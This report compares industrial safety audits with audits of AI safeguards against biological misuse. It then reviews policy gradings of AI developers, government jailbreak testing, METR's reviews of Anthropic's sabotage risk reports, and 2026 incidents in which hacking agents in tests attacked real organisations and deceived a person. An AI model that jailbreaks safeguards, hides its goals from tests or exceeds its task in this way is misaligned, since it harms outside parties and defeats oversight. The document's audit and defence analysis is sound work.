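A bow-tie would not have shown this weakness, because it does not show timing. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar case using system-theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system. In their example, an automated policy check approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late. An auditor could use this method alongside the bow-tie to look for other delays.

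### Checking the system that customers use

For the coverage check, the auditor should build a list of products from billing and traffic records, then compare it with the safety team's list. Suppose the safety team's list omits only an old version that the cloud partner still sells, and that version accounts for 2% of use. The developer could truthfully report 98% coverage. But more than 2% of dangerous requests could go to the old version, because people who want to misuse the model have a reason to look for a version the safeguard doesn't cover.

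The auditor also asks who approved each exemption, why the customer needs it, when it ends and which safeguards still apply. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that the classifiers would normally block, but probably not for every employee or after its project ends.

Next, the auditor compares the live software with the version that the developer tested. The equivalent of Buncefield's missing padlock could be a setting that an engineer loosened to reduce complaints. To check safely that the classifiers are connected to each product, the developer can program them to block a harmless phrase, which the auditor then sends from an ordinary account on each one. If a product answers the phrase, the classifiers are not connected to it. This test doesn't show whether the classifiers recognise dangerous content, just as sending an electrical signal to a gas plant's controller doesn't test the detectors.

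Independent tests address that question. Vetted specialists write both dangerous and legitimate requests, store them securely and publish only the results. If the classifiers block 190 of 200 dangerous requests, the measured rate is 95%, but the true rate for such requests could reasonably be anywhere from 91% to 98%. The auditor should run a larger test before relying on such a narrow pass.

Large tests are much easier to run on an AI safeguard than in a gas plant. Software can send a model 3,000 requests in a day without wearing anything out, although specialists still need time to write realistic requests and judge the answers.

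### Checking the people

Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly detects problems, and reduces risk only if it leads to timely action. The auditor therefore checks how staff handled past alerts, using a random sample because staff might choose flattering ones. A second specialist judges each conversation without knowing what the reviewer decided. The auditor also compares response times with the requirements, looking separately at nights, weekends and days with unusually many alerts.

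Past alerts don't show what the classifiers missed, so someone has to search conversations that raised no alert. Most of these are innocent, and many are private. The developer could run a slower, more thorough classifier over old records and let a vetted specialist read only the conversations it flags. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of AI-assisted analysis for information too sensitive for a company to share directly. But the auditor then depends on another classifier, which may miss the same conversations.

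The drill should be unannounced, perhaps at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. The auditor sends a test request that should trigger a high-priority alert and times how long the reviewer takes to read it, reach a decision and suspend the account. The auditor then tries to use the same account in every other product. Even if the reviewer responds quickly and correctly, the user may still have access, for example if the suspension works in the chat app but not in the cloud partner's version.

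Changes in staffing matter as much as changes in software. If the developer has moved night-time reviews to a contractor, the auditor should find out whether the contractor's staff can suspend an account themselves or have to wake someone who can. The auditor should also check the fault list for old entries that are more serious than staff realised, as some were at American nuclear plants.

### What the auditor needs to see

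An outsider with only an ordinary account could not carry out most of these steps. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that auditors who see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks, but find little agreement on how much access outsiders should have or how to secure it. Developers have reason to worry about theft and leaks, and a complete bow-tie with test results would show an attacker where to look for weaknesses.

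Brundage and colleagues propose that some members of an audit team examine the most sensitive information on the developer's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This arrangement would suit steps 4 and 5. The team could publish its conclusion and the number of tests, and give the details only to the company's board and sometimes to regulators.

The auditor's independence also matters. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early AI audits described as "external", the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. At a minimum, the developer in an end-to-end audit should not choose the sample of alerts, the test requests or the time of the drill.

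Even with all this access, the auditor has to trust the developer to some extent. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judged in January 2026 that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. For example, an auditor who sees a live system's settings on an engineer's screen can't be certain that all customers use that system, although tests from ordinary accounts make deception harder.

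### Attackers who learn

People who want to misuse a model can learn from its refusals and from one another, whereas a gas leak does not adapt to the detectors. Touzet and colleagues warn that treating repeated attacks as independent, identical trials underestimates the risk that one will eventually succeed. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The competition shows how many successful attacks a large group of motivated people can find, although the attacks were not specifically about biological weapons.

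Industrial security offers a partial answer. An AI developer can define its attackers' skill, time and resources in advance, as Norway's regulator did in its supply-base scenario, and have independent testers play the attackers. It can also set a requirement for repairs, such as closing any newly discovered weakness within 48 hours, which the auditor can check against the fault list.

But the result may not last. A safeguard that blocks 95% of requests one day may block far fewer the next if someone has published a new way past it, whereas a working valve will almost certainly still work a day later. Even a long run of clean tests supports a conclusion only about attacks similar to those tested.

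### Safeguards built on the same model

The developer may have built its classifiers from the model they protect, and may use the same model to sort alerts for the reviewers. A request that causes an error in the model, the classifiers or the alert sorting could then cause errors in all three, which would be a common-cause failure.

The auditor can measure part of this overlap. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of dangerous requests and the classifiers miss 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.5% of requests. But if the classifiers miss 40% of the requests that the model failed to refuse, both fail on 4%, which is eight times as many. Testing each separately would not reveal the difference, so the auditor should test the classifiers on requests that the model failed to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate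 the remaining risk from how safeguards perform together as well as individually.

The auditor can also ask what the safeguards have in common, as SINTEF did with valves that shared a maintenance crew. The safeguards might fail together because they share a base model, training examples or the team that wrote the definition of a dangerous request. Looking for shared causes reduces the problem but does not solve it, because the measured overlap applies only to the requests in the test. Buying a classifier from another company may not help much if both companies trained on similar data.

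### Results that expire

According to Brundage and colleagues, audit conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a developer makes a relevant change every two weeks, and each change has a 1 in 20 chance of weakening the safeguard without anyone noticing. After six months, there is about a 49% chance that at least one change has weakened it.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. For this safeguard, the conditions might cover the model, the classifier version, the settings and the list of exemptions. Automated tests could run after every software change, and auditors could return after a major release or incident. They would examine subjects that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals. Campos and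 colleagues also want developers to monitor their control indicators continuously.

This works best for the technical elements. An automated test can show within minutes that a new classifier performs worse, but not that two experienced reviewers have resigned or that false alarms have made the others careless. Someone also has to decide which changes are large enough to bring the auditors back, and a developer in a hurry may class too many as minor. Even changes that are minor individually could together weaken the safeguard.

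### Who decides that 95% is enough?

Industrial companies have decades of experience with valves and detectors, but many AI safeguards are new, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well they work as severely limited. An auditor can find that a classifier blocks 95% of test requests but has no established standard for judging whether that rate is good.

An audit can still be useful without an outside standard. Norwegian regulation also leaves companies to set many of their own performance requirements. An auditor can check whether an AI developer meets the targets it has chosen and whether those targets support its claims about risk. In the invented example, the safeguard failed the second check.

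Developers may choose easy targets. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria, which helps, but two auditors might then reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard. Campos and colleagues would derive the target from a tolerable level of risk, ideally set by regulators, but they concede that the link between a model's capabilities and the risk is still hard to quantify. Without an agreed figure, one developer could pass its audit by blocking 90% of dangerous requests, while another that had promised 99% could fail by blocking 98%.

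## What reviews and incidents at AI developers have shown

AI developers don't have the decades of inspection records that exist for nuclear plants and oil platforms. Since 2025, however, outsiders have graded the companies' safety policies, tested some of their safeguards and checked the evidence behind a few of their claims about risk. In the summer of 2026, developers and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests. These cases give a first idea of what each kind of check can find at an AI company.

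### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

Many large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They took their 65 criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

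Two researchers divided the first scoring between them, and two others checked every score for consistency. Each criterion could earn from 0% to 100%, and a firm promise ("we will") earned more than a loose one ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any competitor had on each criterion:

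| Area | Median score | Score with every competitor's best provision |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect the demanding standard that Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose, but some of the gaps are basic. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Without such a limit, an auditor can't judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

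SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

The right-hand column of the table also shows a weakness of this kind of review, because a typical company could triple its score by copying its competitors' text without changing any safeguards. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and they assessed whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. A company that set its danger threshold far too high would still get credit for having one, and a company with good practices but little documentation would score badly.

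They do mention one promise that a company did not keep, which nobody could have learned from its framework alone. xAI had committed in the framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the same twelve companies' policies without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that all twelve have some provision for accountability, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight include conditions for halting development. A reviewer using a checklist would therefore tick accountability for all twelve, even though Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the companies no marks for internal audit.

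### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and current harms, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how to weight the 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The three companies that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

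Five companies appear in both gradings:

| Company | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two sets of framework grades put the companies in almost the same order, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the gradings were not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own experts did the scoring. If SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, both gradings could be wrong for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure.

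The companies had also revised some of their frameworks in between. The 34% is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The institute's experts criticised the new version for weakening Anthropic's commitment to pause development.

The Future of Life Institute did see some evidence of how things work in practice. Its experts looked at results on public safety benchmarks, known incidents, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. It also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five returned it. But it could not verify what the companies said, so it had to assume their official reports were truthful. It could not assess what they spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

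For example, neither grading could have revealed that a classifier was missing from one product. Finding such a gap requires access to the product and preferably to the safeguard's design.

### Government testers with inside access

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had that kind of access. Both work with AI developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published in September, describe the results.

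The testers mostly looked for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of dangerous requests. CAISI also tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software for a customer.

| | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
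|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | AI Security Institute | CAISI | Both |
| Access | Prototypes, models without some guardrails, internal policies, the reasoning of the monitoring software | Early access, then the released product | Prototypes, models with and without safeguards, design documents, live classifier scores |
| Findings | More than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities | Two flaws that could let an attacker take over a customer's session | Several kinds of disguised request that the classifiers missed, including universal jailbreaks |
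| Repairs | Changes to the product, the enforcement of policies and the classifiers | Both flaws fixed within one business day | Patches, and a new architecture for the safeguard |
| Not reported | The share of attacks blocked; how long it takes to ban an account | How much of the product CAISI covered | The share of attacks blocked before and after the repairs; how staff handle alerts |

Some of these findings support testing a safeguard as a whole. The AI Security Institute found configuration faults in OpenAI's products that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. More accurate classifiers would not have helped, because this content never reached them. CAISI at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of misleading the AI, and the attack worked about half the time. Someone who tested the software and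 the AI separately could have passed both.

The tests revealed less about what happens after an alert, because OpenAI had switched off its account bans so that the institute's testers could keep working. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many alerts along the way. OpenAI argues that it would therefore probably notice a real attacker and eventually ban them. This is plausible, but it depends on the bans, which were off during the tests. To check this, someone would have to switch the bans back on and measure how long OpenAI takes to ban a suspicious account, as in the drill proposed for the invented developer.

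The public also has to rely largely on the companies for these results. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute welcomes the two accounts and describes its purpose as informing governments and helping developers strengthen their systems. That is different from certifying to outsiders that a safeguard is good enough. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but this doesn't show that they are strong enough.

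Even so, the testers had much of the access that an end-to-end audit needs, and both companies say it helped. Anthropic adds that repeated testing finds more complex faults than a single evaluation. OpenAI's engineers met the institute's testers roughly once a week for about three months, fixed the faults the testers had found and let them try again. An annual audit would have allowed only one such round.

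### Half of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's classifiers are part of a larger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which the company first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them but could not rule it out. The protections consist of safeguards against misuse, aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, and security measures to prevent criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights.

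The government tests that Anthropic describes concerned the first part. They provide no evidence about the second, which is a barrier on a separate path of the bow-tie.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards against misuse meet its own standard. The published version leaves out sensitive details that could help an attacker, so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check all of the evidence.

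*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes newer classifiers that Anthropic has since built. They refused only 0.05% of real customer traffic, so the rate of false alarms can't be higher than that. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight dangerous questions, and no single attack got answers to all eight that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

This is a good result, but the test would count an attack as a failure even if it got seven detailed answers, and one answer might be all that a particular criminal wanted. The amount of testing also limits what the result can show. If every hour of testing had the same independent chance of success, then by the rule of three, 1,700 hours without a success would be compatible with a rate of about one every 570 hours. At that rate, a thousand people who each tried for an hour might find one or two universal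 jailbreaks. Real attackers may do worse than trained testers, or better if they learn from one another.

A safeguard's record may also reveal little about the next model or a different kind of misuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This was in May 2026, a year after the institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards. The test concerned hacking, so it doesn't show that the biological safeguards had become worse. But a customer who had read about the earlier improvements could easily have expected the testers to need longer.

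### How METR checked Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular way. METR has reviewed several of these, examining each report's argument and evidence instead of attacking a safeguard. This corresponds to the first two steps of the invented audit.

METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means actions by the model itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic provided the report's full text, including five passages it had removed from the public version. It also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have some downside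 for Anthropic and would add little to public understanding of the risk.

METR's reviewers rated each step of the argument separately. Anthropic had listed eight ways sabotage could happen and claimed that each added little risk. METR agreed about five and mostly agreed about the other three. It was uncertain about one important supporting claim, that Opus 4.6 would very probably be unable to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Overall, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

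The correspondence revealed problems that were not in Anthropic's report. An automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and Anthropic's staff had made only a basic check of those. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological flaws, which probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. The direction of the error was mildly reassuring, but the flaws also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments, just as an auditor who finds one unsound barrier should worry more about the rest.

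METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

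Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The follow-up could only correct answers that were too high, because nobody asked the other 11 whether theirs were too low. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

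METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. An audit can therefore reject a company's argument without rejecting its conclusion. Rejecting the argument still matters because the same weak survey could wrongly produce the same reassuring answer for the next model. The reviewers recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%.

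The reviews have limits. METR did not inspect working safeguards for them, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it did not use this power or remove anything from the review of automated research. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redacting sensitive details. METR started the second review on 6 March and published it on 8 May (METR, 2026), by which time Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the conclusions did not cover.

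### Cybersecurity tests that reached real targets

Developers test how well an AI agent can hack by giving it a practice target. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in such tests had broken into real systems.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

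On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April.

Days later, the AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in its own testing. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the institute as saying it had never before seen such severe, unprompted deception of a real person.

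| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should have kept the test away from real targets | Separation from outside systems | The configuration of the tests | No network barrier, because the institute allowed internet access |
| How it failed | The agents reached and attacked another company's systems | The configuration was wrong | The agents went beyond their task |
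| Detection | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended | Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, after tests that went back to April | The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it |

The institute stresses that its agents did not escape from a sealed environment. In a statement quoted by Mobile Europe, it says it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. It adds that these choices have been common practice in such tests.

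The common practice of testing hacking ability with the usual safeguards off is a coupling factor, in the sense that SINTEF's researchers used for valves with the same maintenance crew. If many organisations test this way, a more capable model can cause problems for several of them at once. The models are another coupling factor. Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's incidents and the institute's, according to Anadolu Agency. These factors don't fully explain the incidents, since Anthropic's tests were also misconfigured.

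An audit of the safeguards on public products would have missed the danger. Even if the classifiers worked perfectly for customers, they could not stop an agent in a test that ran without them. A bow-tie built around human misuse, like the invented one for biological weapons, would also leave out this threat, because nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone.

The policy reviews had given some general warning, but an engineer could not have used it to find the wrong setting in a particular test. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped at all twelve companies, which mostly described research they hoped to do. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before deploying it widely within the company.

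METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the closely related risk of agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered the month ending on 16 March. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face almost four months later, a long time in a field where an audit's conclusions can go out of date within weeks.

In an end-to-end audit of the test environment, the auditor could have tried to contact a harmless outside computer from inside the environment before the agents started. If the attempt succeeded, the environment was not sealed, and the auditor could also have timed how long anyone took to notice and shut the test down. This check would have had a good chance of catching a wrongly configured connection. It would have been less useful against agents that find a new way out, so the auditor would also have needed to know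 who watches the agents, how quickly that person can stop them and whether this works at night.

A short trial might not have revealed the problem. Unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of the institute's runs. If each run had an independent 8% chance of one, a trial of ten runs would include none about 43% of the time. The true figure would depend on the model, because Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions.

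Anthropic and OpenAI had the best policy grades and were the first to report such incidents, but this doesn't show that the grades are worthless. The two companies also build some of the most capable models, and they looked for incidents and disclosed them. A company that ran fewer tests or kept quiet would have fewer incidents on record. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. This is less likely because the institute, which has no models to sell, saw similar behaviour in its own tests.

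After the incidents, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR and had made changes in the meantime. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

### What the new rules ask for

Governments have begun to turn safety frameworks into legal duties. The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. One criterion, quoted by METR, requires measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. An auditor can check whether a framework meets this criterion, but it covers how the company classifies a model, not whether its safeguards work.

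California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that publishes a framework can therefore still break the law by not following it. Stelling and colleagues report that each violation of a company's own framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

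Finding a violation may require inspecting the working safeguards, but the company is obliged to do only what its own text says. Developers may therefore write "as appropriate" instead of setting a time limit, which would leave auditors with less to test.

The Future of Life Institute lists two more state laws in force or due to take effect, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The institute gave its experts the relevant provisions as background but did not ask them to grade companies on compliance.

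Anthropic has also made a voluntary commitment to outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company aims to have credible, independent parties review its risk reports, but the firm commitment is narrower. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that a review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic also considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore helps to decide whether it needs an outside reviewer. Such a review would mainly test the company's argument, although a reviewer with enough access could ask for evidence that the safeguards work.

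The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. It had not done so for the company's August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026). The company's report covers events up to 15 July, about two weeks before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. An outside reviewer could have asked whether those incidents changed any of the report's conclusions.
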